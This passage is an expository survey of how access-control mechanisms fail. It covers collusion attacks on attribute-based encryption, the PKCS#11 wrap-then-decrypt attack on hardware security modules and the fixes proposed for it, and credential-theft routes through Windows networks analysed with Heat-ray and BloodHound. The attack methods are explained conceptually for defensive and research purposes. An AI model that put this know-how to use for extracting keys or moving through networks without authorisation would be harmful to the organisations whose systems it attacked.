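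If attribute keys were shares of this kind, Alice and Bob could combine theirs. Sahai and Waters avoided this in the first attribute-based scheme by giving each user a different polynomial with the same value at zero, as Chase (2007) explains in *Multi-authority Attribute Based Encryption*. If Alice's line is 5 + 2x and Bob's is 5 + 4x, her share at x = 1 is 7 and his at x = 2 is 13. Combining them gives 2 × 7 − 13 = 1, not the secret, 5.

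### One random number in every part of a key

In the hospital's case, the person who encrypts the record chooses the policy, possibly years after the issuer made the keys. The secret therefore has to be split inside the file, so every reader works with the same shares. To prevent pooling, Bethencourt and colleagues instead make the keys differ between readers.

The scheme works with powers of a public element g. Calculating g^x from x is easy, but recovering x from g^x is infeasible. It also uses a pairing e, a function that takes two such powers and multiplies their exponents, so that e(g^a, g^b) = e(g, g)^(ab). The result belongs to a different group of elements, so nobody can pair it again.

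The issuer has two secret numbers, α and β. For each user it picks a random number r, and for each of her attributes j another random number r_j. Her key consists of

D = g^((α+r)/β),

and, for each attribute j,

D_j = g^r · H(j)^(r_j) and D′_j = g^(r_j),

where H(j) is a hash that turns the attribute's name into an element of the group.

To encrypt a message M for "doctor AND cardiology", the hospital picks a random number s and splits it into two shares, q(1) for "doctor" and q(2) for "cardiology", with s = 2q(1) − q(2) as in the example above. The file contains the masked message M · e(g, g)^(αs), the element C = g^(βs), and two elements for each attribute. For "doctor" these are g^(q(1)) and H(doctor)^(q(1)). To recover M, Carol has to compute the mask e(g, g)^(αs) and divide it out, which takes four steps.

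1. She pairs D_doctor with g^(q(1)) and divides by the pairing of D′_doctor with H(doctor)^(q(1)). The hashes cancel, which leaves e(g, g)^(r·q(1)).
2. She does the same for "cardiology" and gets e(g, g)^(r·q(2)).
3. She squares the first result and divides by the second, which gives e(g, g)^(rs).
4. She pairs D with C. Here β cancels, and the result is e(g, g)^(αs + rs). Dividing by the result of step 3 leaves the mask.

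The table shows the exponents for α = 10 and s = 5, with shares of 7 and 9. The target is αs = 50.

| Step | Carol alone (r = 2) | Alice (r = 3) and Bob (r = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. "Doctor" share times r | 2 × 7 = 14 | 3 × 7 = 21, from Alice's key |
| 2. "Cardiology" share times r | 2 × 9 = 18 | 4 × 9 = 36, from Bob's key |
| 3. Twice the first minus the second | 28 − 18 = 10 | 42 − 36 = 6 |
| 4. Exponent from D and C | 5 × (10 + 2) = 60 | 65 with Alice's D, 70 with Bob's |
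| Step 4 minus step 3 | 50 | 59 or 64 |

Alice and Bob's attempt fails at step 3. To remove r from the pairing of her own D, Alice needs 3 × 5 = 15, which she could compute from 3 × 7 = 21 and 3 × 9 = 27. She has 21, but she can get 27 only from a cardiology part containing her own r, and Bob's part gives 36. With numbers this small, she could multiply 36 by 3/4 to get 27. In the real scheme, the numbers are exponents that neither of them can read (160 bits long in the 2007 software), so they don't know what to multiply by.

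Alice can't use her doctor part on the cardiology share either. That part contains the hash of "doctor", which cancels only against the same hash in the file, and the file combines the cardiology share with the hash of "cardiology".

Binding adds little computation here. Carol's decryption takes five pairings, or under 30 milliseconds at the speeds that Bethencourt and colleagues measured on a Pentium 4 workstation. Their security proof covers only attackers who use the group operations and the pairing, without exploiting how a computer represents the group's elements. They called this a limitation. In 2008, Waters published three constructions whose proofs rest instead on specific assumptions about pairings.

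### Several issuers and a global identifier

A single issuer can put the same r in every part of a key because it makes the whole key at once. But different organisations may issue the parts, as when a medical board certifies doctors and a hospital certifies its departments. Chase's example is a file that anyone with two of three credentials can open: a Rhode Island driver's licence, a Rhode Island voter registration and a Brown University student ID, each recorded by a different organisation. If each organisation picked its own r, the parts of one person's key wouldn't work together. If they left r out, different people could combine their parts.

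Chase first considers letting each issuer run its own copy of the Sahai–Waters scheme, with the master secret divided between them. If the secret is 50, the board's attributes could let a user recover 20 and the hospital's 30. Users can't pool two keys from the same issuer, but Alice can recover the 20 and Bob the 30, and together they have 50. No scheme can prevent this while the issuers know users only by their attributes. A request from Alice to the board and one from Bob to the hospital would look the same as two requests from Carol, so the issuers would give out the same keys.

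Chase therefore gives each user a global identifier, such as a name or social security number, which every issuer must be able to check and no other user may be able to claim. Each issuer puts the identifier through its own pseudorandom function and uses the output as its share of the secret for that user. The shares no longer add up to the same total for everyone, so a trusted central party that knows all the functions gives each user a correction. Alice's shares might be 12 and 30 with a correction of 8, and Bob's 25 and 5 with a correction of 20, so each set adds up to 50. If they combine Alice's 12 from the board with Bob's 5 from the hospital, they have 17, and adding Alice's or Bob's correction gives 25 or 37 rather than 50.

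The central party can decrypt every message, so one break-in there would expose them all. Lewko and Waters (2011), in *Decentralizing Attribute-Based Encryption*, removed it. They replaced the shared random number with H(GID), a hash of the global identifier, which any issuer can calculate without talking to the others. For attribute i, an issuer with secret numbers α_i and y_i gives the user

K = g^(α_i) · H(GID)^(y_i).

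The person encrypting the file now splits two numbers, the secret s and zero. With s = 5, the shares are again 7 and 9. The line 3x splits zero into 3 and 6, since 2 × 3 − 6 = 0. If Carol's hashed identifier is g^a, her key parts yield the exponents 7 + 3a and 9 + 6a. Twice the first minus the second is 5, and a has disappeared. If Alice's identifier gives a and Bob's gives b, they get

2(7 + 3a) − (9 + 6b) = 5 + 6(a − b),

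which is 5 only when a and b are equal.

This depends on hashes that have no usable relation to one another. Lewko and Waters considered replacing the hash with a fixed polynomial of degree d, which would have simplified the assumptions behind the proof, but found that d + 1 or more colluding users could then attack the system. It also depends on clerks checking identities correctly. If the hospital lets Bob register under Alice's identifier, he gets a cardiology part that can be combined with her doctor part.

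### How published schemes failed

Many later designs claimed this protection but did not provide it. In *A Bunch of Broken Schemes* (2021), Marloes Venema and Greg Alpár set out a method for finding such failures by hand. They attacked 11 schemes, including DAC-MACS, a multi-issuer design for cloud storage, according to Kudelski Security's *Practical attacks against attribute based encryption* (2021).

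*ACABELLA* (de la Piedra, Venema and Alpár, 2023) summarises the method and automates it. The analyst writes down the exponents in the keys and the file, as in the table above. Attackers can pair a part of a key with a part of the file, which multiplies two exponents. They can then multiply each result by any number they choose and add the results up. If some sum comes to αs, the scheme is broken. The analyst can use linear algebra to look for such a sum, by making each available product a row of a matrix and testing whether the row for αs is a combination of the others. If it isn't, the analyst can prove it with a short list of numbers that a person can check by hand.

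The method looks for two kinds of attack. In a decryption attack, users who are not entitled to a file combine their keys to open it. In a master-key attack, they recover a value that opens every file. For schemes with several issuers, the analyst can also assume that an issuer is corrupt and add its secrets to what the attackers know.

*ACABELLA* includes a 2017 scheme by Ambrona and colleagues as an example. A file requires two attributes, and two users have one each. As in the 2007 scheme, every key contains its own random number, but a user of the 2017 scheme can cancel that number with a single attribute, before combining anything. If s = 5 is split into 7 and −2, and α = 10, the first user gets 70 and the second gets −20. Neither result still contains its owner's random number, so the two add up to αs = 50. In the 2007 scheme, the corresponding results still contain the random number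 r, which cancels only after one user has met the whole policy.

Ambrona and colleagues' software tool for proving such schemes secure examined one key at a time, relying on a theorem that this was enough. Riepel and Wee later found an error in the theorem's proof, and the attack by two users shows that the theorem is false. Expert cryptographers had made the same mistake as a reviewer who approves grants one by one without checking what they allow together. The newer tool does check for pooling, usually within seconds, and de la Piedra and colleagues used it to prove the 2007 scheme secure. It can't yet produce proofs for schemes with several issuers.

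Some released software has included broken schemes. Kudelski Security describes one, designed for connected devices, that several open-source libraries offered. Javier Herranz had shown that it and other schemes built on elliptic curves without pairings were insecure.

Researchers are still finding new failures. *Cryptanalysis and Repair of "Decentralized Multi-authority ABE for NC¹ from BDH"* (October 2026) turns a gap in a multi-issuer scheme's security proof into an attack. Colluding users recover the message when corrupt issuers expose the masks that tie the users' keys to their identities. The repair adds randomness during encryption without changing the keys or the file size. The same weakness affects two related schemes by Datta and Pal, even when the users' attributes and those of the corrupt issuers together don't satisfy the policy.

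The Lewko–Waters scheme has held up better. Its original proof assumed that the attacker chooses at the start which issuers to corrupt. Datta, Tomida and Vanjani, in *Fully Adaptive Decentralized MA-ABE*, show that it is also secure against an attacker who chooses them during the attack. It is reasonable to trust an old, widely examined scheme over a new one with better features, especially since several of the broken schemes were designed for particular uses.

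### Lending, sharing and issuing too much

The random number r ties the parts of Carol's key to one another, but it does not tie the key to Carol. If she gives Bob a copy of the whole key, it works equally well for him, as a bearer token would. Services can bind an access token to its holder by requiring further proof when someone presents it, but Carol decrypts on her own machine, where no server checks her identity or records the decryption.

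Bethencourt and colleagues include a procedure for making keys for other people. Carol can take her key, drop some attributes and add fresh random numbers, and the result is as good as a key from the issuer. This attenuation is useful for least privilege, since she can give a program a key for "cardiology" alone. She can also keep both attributes in the new key and give it to Bob. The procedure does not help Alice and Bob pool their keys, because each can add a number to r throughout a key, but they don't know which number would make their values of r match.

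An ordinary key is data, so nobody can prove that they have deleted every copy. *PKE and ABE with Collusion-Resistant Secure Key Leasing* (2025) proposes keys that are quantum states, which are physically impossible to copy. Once a user returns a certificate proving that she deleted her key, she can no longer decrypt with it. This would help with keys leased for a limited time, but it needs quantum hardware, and the user can still keep whatever she has already decrypted.

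Carol can send Bob the decrypted record instead of lending him her key. This gives him authority without permission, and no encryption scheme can prevent it, because anyone who can read a record can also copy it.

The encryption also depends on the issuer assigning attributes correctly. If the hospital marks Bob as a doctor by mistake, his key opens the record just as a doctor's would. Attributes are also hard to revoke, because whoever encrypts a file doesn't check who has left. Bethencourt and colleagues suggest putting an expiry date in each key and having the policy compare it with the date of encryption. A clerk who changes departments then can't open files encrypted after his key expires, but he can still open older ones.

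With several issuers, there may be nobody who can see that one person has collected too much access. Lewko and Waters consider it an advantage that issuers don't need to know about each other. The medical board may be right to certify Dave as a doctor, and the hospital may be right to put him in cardiology for a month's research on billing. His two key parts carry the same identifier, so together they open every record encrypted for cardiologists, but each issuer's list shows only one of the parts.

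## Hardware key stores: two permitted uses that expose a protected key

A user of attribute-based encryption keeps her key on her own machine, where an intruder can copy it. Banks, governments and certificate authorities often keep important keys in a hardware security module (HSM) instead. An HSM is a tamper-resistant machine that encrypts, decrypts and signs on request but is meant never to release the keys themselves. Smart cards and USB security tokens do the same job on a smaller scale. A program refers to each key by a handle, a label that reveals nothing about the key's value.

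An intruder who takes over the program can still use the keys. Focardi and Luccio (2021), in *A Formally Verified Configuration for Hardware Security Modules in the Cloud*, give the example of a certificate authority, which signs the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. An intruder with access to the authority's hardware security module (HSM) can sign false certificates, but once the authority shuts him out, it can revoke those certificates and carry on. If he gets a copy of the root signing key, he can keep signing unseen on his own machine, and the authority has to revoke the root key, which invalidates every certificate signed with it. An HSM is therefore supposed to let a program use a key while keeping the key's value out of the program's closure.

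### Handles and attributes

Most HSMs and tokens can be operated through PKCS#11, an interface standard that RSA Security developed in 1995 and the standards body OASIS took over in 2012. After a user logs in with a PIN, her program can call functions on the stored keys. Each handle to a key has a set of true-or-false attributes that determine what the device will do with the key.

| Attribute | Meaning when set |
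|---|---|
| Sensitive | The device must not output the key unencrypted |
| Extractable | The device may output the key encrypted under another key |
| Wrap | The key may encrypt other keys for export |
| Unwrap | The key may decrypt other keys for import |
| Encrypt | The key may encrypt data |
| Decrypt | The key may decrypt data |

Wrapping lets an owner back up a key outside the device or move it to another. Programs can switch most attributes on and off, but the standard forbids switching "sensitive" off or switching "extractable" back on. Its designers accepted that malicious software on the host computer might steal the PIN, but claimed that even this could not compromise a sensitive key, because "a key that is sensitive will always remain sensitive".

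### Wrap, then decrypt

Clulow (2003), in *On the Security of PKCS #11*, showed how to obtain a sensitive key with two permitted calls. They correspond to two derivation rules:

- Whoever can use a key K with "wrap" set, and a key S with "extractable" set, can obtain S encrypted under K.
- Whoever has something encrypted under K, and can use K with "decrypt" set, can obtain its contents.

Suppose S is sensitive and K has both "wrap" and "decrypt" set. The intruder asks the device to wrap S under K, and the device returns a ciphertext. He sends the ciphertext back as ordinary data to decrypt under K, and the device returns S in plaintext. The "sensitive" attribute doesn't prevent this, because the device can't distinguish a wrapped key from other encrypted data. As in the backup example, neither permission alone is enough to expose S.

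The intruder can ask the device to generate a key with both attributes instead of finding an existing one. The attack in Centenaro and Focardi's *Fixing PKCS#11 by key-diversification* starts with this request, so it takes three permitted calls in all. Reviewing the keys already on the device would therefore miss the problem if programs can create new ones.

An owner can block the attack by making S unextractable, but then she can't use wrapping to back it up or move it. Clulow also found attacks on unextractable keys. One PKCS#11 function creates a new key by flipping chosen bits of an existing one. An intruder could use it to make 65,536 (2^16) variants of a 56-bit key for the DES cipher, encrypt the same known text under each, and store the results. He would then try keys on his own computer until one produced a stored result. That key would be one of the variants, and he could flip the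 chosen bits back to get the original.

Finding one particular DES key takes 2^55 tries on average, but finding any one of 65,536 takes only 2^39. Clulow pointed out that Richard Clayton and Mike Bond had already built a machine that could make that many tries in 22 hours, using a circuit board that cost about $1,000. Longer keys make this search impractical, but they don't prevent the wrap-then-decrypt attack.

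### Checking an interface whose permissions can change

Forbidding any key from having "wrap" and "decrypt" set at the same time is not enough to protect S. An intruder could wrap S under K, switch "wrap" off, switch "decrypt" on and then decrypt the result. An analyst therefore has to track the attributes as they change. The closure procedure can't do this, because it would still count an attribute as set after a program had switched it off.

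*Formal Analysis of PKCS#11* (Delaune, Kremer and Steel, 2008) models these changes. Each state records what the intruder knows and the current value of every attribute on every handle. Each rule specifies what the intruder must know and which attributes must be on or off before it can be applied. Applying a rule adds to his knowledge, changes some attributes, or both. He never loses knowledge, but attributes can be switched on or off. A key can have several handles with different attributes, which two earlier models did not allow. The model assumes perfect encryption, so the intruder can decrypt something himself only if he has the right key.

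No algorithm can decide for every system of this kind whether the intruder can learn a sensitive key. Delaune and colleagues made the question answerable with two restrictions. One limits each operation to certain kinds of input, such as a key or a ciphertext, which stops messages from growing without limit. They proved that this restriction doesn't hide any attacks in their model of PKCS#11, because if an attack exists, so does one that uses only the permitted kinds of input.

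That was not enough, because an intruder who can keep generating new keys and handles can still produce infinitely many states. They also fixed the number of keys and handles, which leaves finitely many states. Harrison and colleagues' safety question becomes answerable in much the same way when nobody can create new objects. The restriction can hide attacks, since a search limited to four handles will miss an attack that needs five for the same key.

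The largest models had 128 true-or-false variables, and a program called NuSMV took between two seconds and about ten minutes to check each configuration. Models larger than these often needed more than the server's four gigabytes of memory. The initial tests used three keys: the sensitive key S, another key K on the device, and the intruder's own key I, which started outside the device. When the program found an attack, Delaune and colleagues added a restriction and ran it again.

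| Pairs of uses that exclude each other | Attack found |
|---|---|
| None | Wrap S under K, then decrypt the result with K |
| Wrap and decrypt | Encrypt I under K as data, import the result as a key, then wrap S under I |
| Also encrypt and unwrap | Wrap K under itself and import it as a second copy, then wrap S under one copy and decrypt with the other |
| Also wrap and unwrap | None, with up to four handles per key |

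The attack in the second row was new. The intruder already knows I, so he can decrypt the wrapped copy of S on his own computer. The exclusions must also be permanent. Once a program has set "wrap" or "decrypt" on a handle, it must not be able to switch that attribute off, or the intruder can use the two attributes in turn.

Adding public keys to the model made another attack possible. Anyone can encrypt with a public key, so the intruder can encrypt I under one whose private half is on the device, import I, and wrap S under I. Version 2.20 of the standard offers a defence called trusted keys. If S has the attribute "wrap with trusted", the device will wrap it only under a key that the security officer, a separate administrator, has marked as trusted. Delaune and colleagues gave S this attribute and marked K as trusted, but the intruder wrapped K under I, learned K, and then wrapped S under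 K. They found no attack when K also had "wrap with trusted" set.

Real devices can still have weaknesses that the model leaves out. Delaune and colleagues warn that a more detailed model of decryption would reveal an attack on the configuration in the table's last row. Secgroup, a security research group at Ca' Foscari University of Venice, describes an attack that the exclusions don't stop. The intruder twice submits the same eight random bytes as if they were a wrapped key. If the device doesn't check the format, it decrypts them to the same unknown key both times. The intruder then has two handles for that key, one that can wrap and one that can decrypt.

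### Tests of commercial tokens in 2010

In 2010, Bortolozzo, Centenaro, Focardi and Steel tested whether commercial products had these weaknesses. Their tool, Tookan, identified which functions a token supported, built a model of it and searched the model for attacks. It then ran any attack it found on the token itself, to rule out false attacks caused by errors in the model.

Of 17 commercially available tokens tested, nine were vulnerable and the other eight had severely restricted functions, according to Secgroup. Every device that could wrap sensitive keys was open to attack. The others left that function out, which prevented the attacks but also stopped owners from exporting those keys for backup or transfer.

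Some of the failures did not involve combining permissions. In Secgroup's table of results, the first attack that Tookan found on six devices was to ask for a sensitive key, which the device returned in breach of the standard. One of the six was the SecurID 800 from RSA, the company behind the standard. The researchers told manufacturers about the flaws at least five months before publishing them. The sample was small and consisted of USB tokens and smart cards, so it is weak evidence about large HSMs at the time and even weaker evidence about devices on sale today.

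### Making conflicting uses permanent

Permanent exclusions need no new cryptography, but an owner can't turn a wrapping key into a data key later, and programs that rely on changing attributes may stop working. The device also has to check and change an attribute in one uninterrupted step. *Automated analysis of security protocols with global state* (2014) describes what happens when it doesn't.

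One call checks that "wrap" is off. Before it switches "decrypt" on, a second call switches "wrap" on and exports S. The first call then switches "decrypt" on, and the intruder can decrypt what he exported.

Exclusions on one device can also fail when two devices share a wrapping key, because neither device has a record of the other's settings. Focardi and Luccio point out that an intruder can wrap S on a device where the shared key has "wrap" set, then decrypt the result on another where the same key has "decrypt" set.

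A secure configuration must therefore also control what an imported key can do. *How to wrap it up*, a proposal for changing the standard's wrapping functions, compares the two most capable earlier configurations. In one, keys lose some of their uses when they move between devices, and in the other, only keys with a particular role can move. Either restriction could be a serious problem for an organisation that expects its HSMs to be interchangeable.

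### Wrapping a key together with its role

The underlying problem is that a wrapped key normally carries no protected record of its attributes, so whoever imports it can choose new ones. Authenticated encryption can fix this by attaching a label that nobody can alter without the device detecting the change. *How to wrap it up* uses numbered levels as labels. Data has level 1, keys that encrypt data have level 2, and keys that wrap other keys have level 3 or higher. A wrapping key can wrap only keys below its own level, and the device restores the original level on import. The device decrypts something as data only if its label is level 1, so it never outputs a wrapped key in unencrypted form.

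Keys keep all their uses when they move, but the proposal disables all attribute changes and forbids wrapping with public keys. Only the security officer can load unencrypted keys, and only during setup. Every device that shares keys must follow the same rules.

Version 2.40 of the standard added suitable encryption methods in 2015, but their interface allowed another attack. These methods turn a key and a starting value into a stream of bits, then flip each bit of the message where the stream has a 1. The standard let the caller choose the starting value, so an intruder could recover S using "wrap" and "encrypt", without "decrypt". For example, if S is 1011 and the stream is 0110, wrapping S gives 1101. If the intruder then has the device encrypt 1101 as data with the same starting value, the same bits flip back to give 1011, which is S.

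To prevent this, the device has to choose the starting values itself and never repeat one. *How to wrap it up* suggests joining the device's serial number to a counter. With a 64-bit counter, a device performing ten million encryptions a second would take about 60,000 years to run out of values.

### Why the standard changed slowly

Clulow expected the repairs to cause problems with backwards compatibility and with other systems. If one manufacturer changes the format of wrapped keys, its devices may be unable to exchange keys with other manufacturers' devices. Blocking attribute changes may break customers' software. Bond's slides on flaws in such interfaces, *Hidden Semantics*, also list the costs of change and accreditation, time to market, and support for old systems.

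Researchers repeatedly asked for wrapping that preserves a key's attributes. One proposal submitted to OASIS would have encrypted each key together with a template of its attributes. Focardi and Luccio reported in 2021 that such requests had failed, and that version 3.0 of PKCS#11 neither mentioned the wrap-then-decrypt attack nor explained how to prevent it. *Adaptive Exploit Generation against Security Devices and Security APIs* (2024) still states that PKCS#11 as a whole is well known not to protect sensitive keys, though individual devices may support only a safer part of it.

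OASIS's *PKCS #11 Specification Version 3.2*, the successor to *PKCS #11 Specification Version 3.1* (2023), includes functions for authenticated wrapping and unwrapping. These functions preserve a key's role only if the device includes the role in the authenticated label and enforces it on import.

### Separate accounts in cloud HSMs

Cloud providers now rent out HSMs that customers operate over a network. They offer the standard interface so that any PKCS#11 program will work, which makes the old fix of disabling dangerous functions harder to apply. Focardi and Luccio therefore leave the interface unchanged and divide the work between accounts.

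Ordinary programs use normal accounts, which can call every function. A separate key manager generates the wrapping keys inside the device, restricts them to wrapping and unwrapping, and makes them unextractable. The security officer marks only these keys as trusted. Every sensitive key must either be unextractable or have "wrap with trusted" set from the start. An intruder using a normal account can't decrypt with a trusted key, replace it with a key they know, or export it to make a second copy.

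Focardi and Luccio used an automated tool to prove that this protects sensitive keys in their model, for any number of users and keys. They also showed how to set it up on Amazon's AWS CloudHSM, where a user can share a key with others without letting them change its attributes. However, trusted keys can't wrap one another, so an organisation can't build a hierarchy of them. It also has to rely on the provider's mechanism to copy them between devices.

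The proof assumes that the intruder controls neither the key manager's account nor the security officer's. The two accounts don't provide separation of duty, because one person may hold both and an intruder who takes over the key manager's account alone can bring back the old attacks. Ordinary programs must therefore not be able to read either account's password.

Even if all of this works, an intruder in a normal account can decrypt any data and sign any message that the account's keys allow while he has access. The same limit applies to services that hold credentials for AI agents. Keeping a key unreadable stops an intruder from copying it, but the owner still has to decide which requests the device should carry out.

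## Cached logins in company networks

Unlike an HSM, which lets a program use a key without reading it, an ordinary office computer usually keeps its users' login secrets in memory, where anyone who controls the computer can copy them. An intruder on one machine can therefore act as the people logged in to it and use their accounts to take over other machines.

### Why a computer keeps login secrets

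Company networks use single sign-on so that people don't have to type a password every time they open a shared file. A user proves her identity once, and her computer then makes requests on her behalf. *Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009) describes how this works in Kerberos, a widely used login system.

1. Alice gives her computer a secret, such as a password. The computer uses it to get a ticket-granting ticket from a central server.
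2. The computer stores this ticket so that it doesn't have to ask her again.
3. When Alice wants something from another machine, her computer shows the stored ticket to the central server and gets a service ticket for that machine.
4. Her computer presents the service ticket to the other machine, as proof that it may act for her.

A service ticket is bound to one destination, so the machine that receives it can't use it to pose as Alice elsewhere. But anyone who copies her ticket-granting ticket from the computer's memory can get service tickets for every machine she can use. Smartcards and other second factors don't prevent this, because Alice has already passed those checks by the time the computer stores the ticket. This isn't a flaw in Kerberos, because a computer needs to hold some credential to act for its user.

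People who work on a remote computer may leave secrets there too, depending on how they connect. Microsoft publishes a reference table for Windows, which includes these cases:

| Use of a remote computer | Reusable secret left in its memory |
|---|---|
| Remote Desktop session | Yes |
| Scheduled task or service running under an account | Yes, and the password is also on disk |
| Opening a shared folder | No |
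| Ordinary PowerShell remote session | No |

The secret may be a ticket, a password or a hash of the password, which Windows accepts in place of the password for some logins. Administrators can often do the same job with or without leaving a secret behind. For example, PsExec, a tool for running commands on another computer, leaves one behind if the administrator types a name and password into the command, but not if she uses her existing login.

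Tickets disappear when the user logs out, so an intruder must find someone already logged in or wait for the next login. The passwords of scheduled tasks and services are on the machine all the time.

### From one computer to many

Dunagan and colleagues call the resulting chain an identity snowball attack. The intruder takes over one computer, uses the identity of someone logged in to it to take over the computers which that person administers, and looks for more logins there. The chain alternates between two derivation rules:

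- Whoever controls a computer can act as anyone logged in to it.
- Whoever can act as a computer's administrator can take control of that computer.

Each of these rules has only one requirement, unlike the rule for opening the backup, which required two credentials at once. An analyst can therefore draw them as arrows between machines and accounts, and find a closure by following the arrows.

Suppose Erin works on a helpdesk and is logged in to two laptops that she is repairing. She is also an administrator of a server that distributes software. Frank, who administers the whole network, is logged in to that server. This gives a graph with five nodes and four arrows:

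Laptop 1 → Erin's account

Laptop 2 → Erin's account

Erin's account → server

server → Frank's account

An intruder can reach three other nodes from each laptop, two from Erin's account, and one from the server, which makes nine routes in all.

| Arrow removed | Routes left | Starting points that still lead to Frank |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 4 |
| Erin's login on one laptop | 6 | 3 |
| Erin's administrator right | 3 | 1 |
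| Frank's login on the server | 5 | 0 |

Removing Erin's administrator right breaks six of the nine routes, more than any other single change. But someone who compromises the server directly can still act as Frank. If the company cares most about Frank's account, it should stop him from logging in to the server. That breaks only four routes, but they include every route to him. The choice also depends on whether Erin or Frank can do without the access they would lose.

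### One organisation's graph

Dunagan and colleagues, who worked at Microsoft Research, built such a graph for a large organisation from 8.5 days of records in March 2007. It had 197,631 machines, 91,563 accounts and 62,725 security groups, which are sets of accounts that receive rights together. About 4.5 million arrows connected them:

| Kind of arrow | Number |
|---|---|
| Machine to an account that logged in to it | 130,796 |
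| Account to a machine it administers | 309,182 |
| Group to a machine it administers | 380,320 |
| Account to a group it belongs to | 3,695,878 |

In a random sample of 1,000 machines where someone had logged in, an intruder could start from any of 981 and go on to compromise more than 1,000 other machines.

This count assumes that people keep logging in to the same machines, so a patient intruder eventually encounters every recorded login. Dunagan and colleagues also tested the assumption most favourable to the defenders, that no login recurs and each ticket disappears immediately after use. From the median of 100 random starting points, the intruder still reached over 700 machines within a day and over 1,000 within four days.

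These routes come from a map of a single organisation, and a firewall might have blocked some of them in practice. Dunagan and colleagues expected other large organisations to be similarly exposed, because granting extra privileges is often the easiest way to do administrative work on Windows. In 2009 they knew of no such attack inside a large company.

### How Heat-ray picks the arrows to remove

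Their system, Heat-ray, looks for a small set of arrows whose removal splits the graph into large parts that can't reach each other. Mathematicians call this the sparsest cut problem. Each arrow e has a cost c(e), which stands for the disruption caused by removing it, and a length d(e), which is 1 if the arrow should go and 0 if it should stay. The distance x(s, t) is the length of the shortest route from machine s to machine t. Heat-ray tries to minimise

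Σ c(e) · d(e) / Σ x(s, t),

where the upper sum covers all arrows and the lower sum covers all pairs of machines. The ratio is small when cheap cuts lie across the routes between many pairs.

Finding the exact answer is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large graph. Heat-ray therefore allows lengths between 0 and 1 and computes only a rough estimate. It runs a limited number of searches from sampled nodes and counts the shortest routes that cross each arrow. This count is the arrow's benefit, b(e). If we count all nine routes in the small example, Erin's administrator right has a benefit of 6, Frank's login 4 and each laptop login 3. On the real graph, the calculation took just under a minute.

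The costs are harder to find because nobody can go through 4.5 million arrows and say whether someone needs each one. Heat-ray starts by setting every cost to 1 and showing an administrator 900 proposals. If she agrees to remove an arrow with a benefit of 500, its cost must be below 500; if she keeps it, the cost must be higher. A support vector machine, a standard machine-learning method for separating two classes, then uses her answers to fit a formula that predicts an arrow's cost from 12 numbers, such as how many accounts and machines point to each of its ends. Heat-ray uses the predicted costs to make the next round of proposals.

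The number of machines that could start a large attack fell from 981 in 1,000 to 453 after one round and to 41 after ten, a reduction of 96%. The ten rounds took less than three hours in total and produced 9,000 proposals, of which 1,745 were acceptable. Learning the costs helped most in rounds three to eight, when a version that left every cost at 1 had on average 21.4% more machines that could start a large attack.

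Dunagan and colleagues judged the proposals themselves, using guidelines they had developed with the organisation's administrators. The 96% figure therefore applies to the graph without the arrows that looked dispensable under those guidelines. It doesn't measure how many users would have complained afterwards.

Most of the first round's effect came from reducing the administrator rights of groups in nine places. Some of these groups had thousands of members. The round also flagged 69 changes to automated scripts, which logged in to many machines with one powerful account and left its ticket on each of them. A safer script uses a service ticket to create a temporary local account on the target machine, does the work under that account and then deletes it. Converting one existing script took fewer than 20 new lines of code. From the third round on, most of the changes were for powerful administrators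 to stop logging in to machines other than their own.

### A few arrows or every account

An organisation could instead cut back its biggest groups and most powerful accounts. Dunagan and colleagues tried this too, allowing 3,000 proposals for groups and 3,000 for accounts.

| Changes | Machines in 1,000 that can still start a large attack |
|---|---|
| None | 981 |
| Limit powerful accounts to logging in on one machine | 776 |
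| Remove administrator rights from groups with the most members and machines | 503 |
| Both of these | 240 |
| Ten rounds of Heat-ray | 41 |

The group rule removed rights from 167 groups, slightly more than the 160 that Heat-ray found, but left twelve times as many dangerous machines as Heat-ray did. Heat-ray had an advantage in that comparison because it also changed logins and scripts. The combined rule is a fairer comparison, and it left about six times as many dangerous machines as Heat-ray.

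Cutting well-chosen arrows therefore helped much more than trimming whatever looked largest. It also let many powerful administrators keep all their rights, which they might need in an emergency, as long as they were careful where they logged in. A reviewer who asked only whether each administrator needed each right would probably have approved those accounts and left their tickets exposed.

Nobody in this experiment reduced every account to the minimum rights it needed. Doing so would presumably have broken more routes, but at far greater expense. Making only a few cuts leaves unnecessary rights in place, and any of them can become part of a new route when someone logs in somewhere new. It seems best to cut the busiest arrows first, then remove the remaining unnecessary rights through ordinary access reviews.

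Later work improved on *Heat-ray*'s heuristic for choosing arrows. *Practical Fixed-Parameter Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (2021) derives optimal choices. In *Scalable Edge Blocking Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (2022), a defender can block an arrow by either revoking access or monitoring it, so people can keep access they need.

### BloodHound and a map that keeps changing

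Attackers can use the same maps. In 2015 the security researcher Will Schroeder popularised "user hunting", finding out where users with powerful accounts are logged in and taking over their sessions. BloodHound, a free tool released the next year, automates much of this search in Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and access in Windows networks. It draws the graph and finds the shortest route to a domain administrator, who controls the whole network. Penetration testers had previously done this by hand, which the abstract of *Six Degrees of Domain Admin*, the talk that introduced BloodHound, calls tedious. Defenders use the tool as well, but *Scalable Edge Blocking Algorithms* notes that it has made Active Directory easier to attack.

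SpecterOps' *State of Attack Path Management* (2025) usefully explains what ordinary reviews miss. It contrasts an access graph, which records what each account may do, with an attack graph, which also records where accounts are logged in. SpecterOps has found companies where every user was an administrator of every workstation, sometimes for years, and nobody had noticed because the users never used the right. An intruder with any one of those accounts could collect logins from all the workstations. SpecterOps makes BloodHound and sells a commercial version, so it has an interest in making the problem look serious.

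An attack graph also goes out of date quickly. Suppose the company has removed Erin's right over the server, and Frank then logs in to laptop 1 to fix a printer. An up-to-date graph would now have an arrow from the laptop to his account, although no assigned rights have changed. The arrow would disappear when he logs out. An audit of assigned rights would miss it, and so would a graph drawn the day before. AdminDroid, another software vendor, notes that the free version of BloodHound shows the network at a single point in time and that someone has to rerun it by hand.

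Heat-ray handles this by treating every login in its records as permanent, which overstates how available some routes are but includes routes that exist only some of the time. *Optimizing Cyber Response Time on Temporal Active Directory Networks Using Decoys* (2024) models the changes directly and assumes the worst case, in which the attacker can also see the graph. Such models are recent. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (2026) reports that none of the earlier work it reviews had represented Active Directory as a graph that changes over time.

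### Administrative tiers

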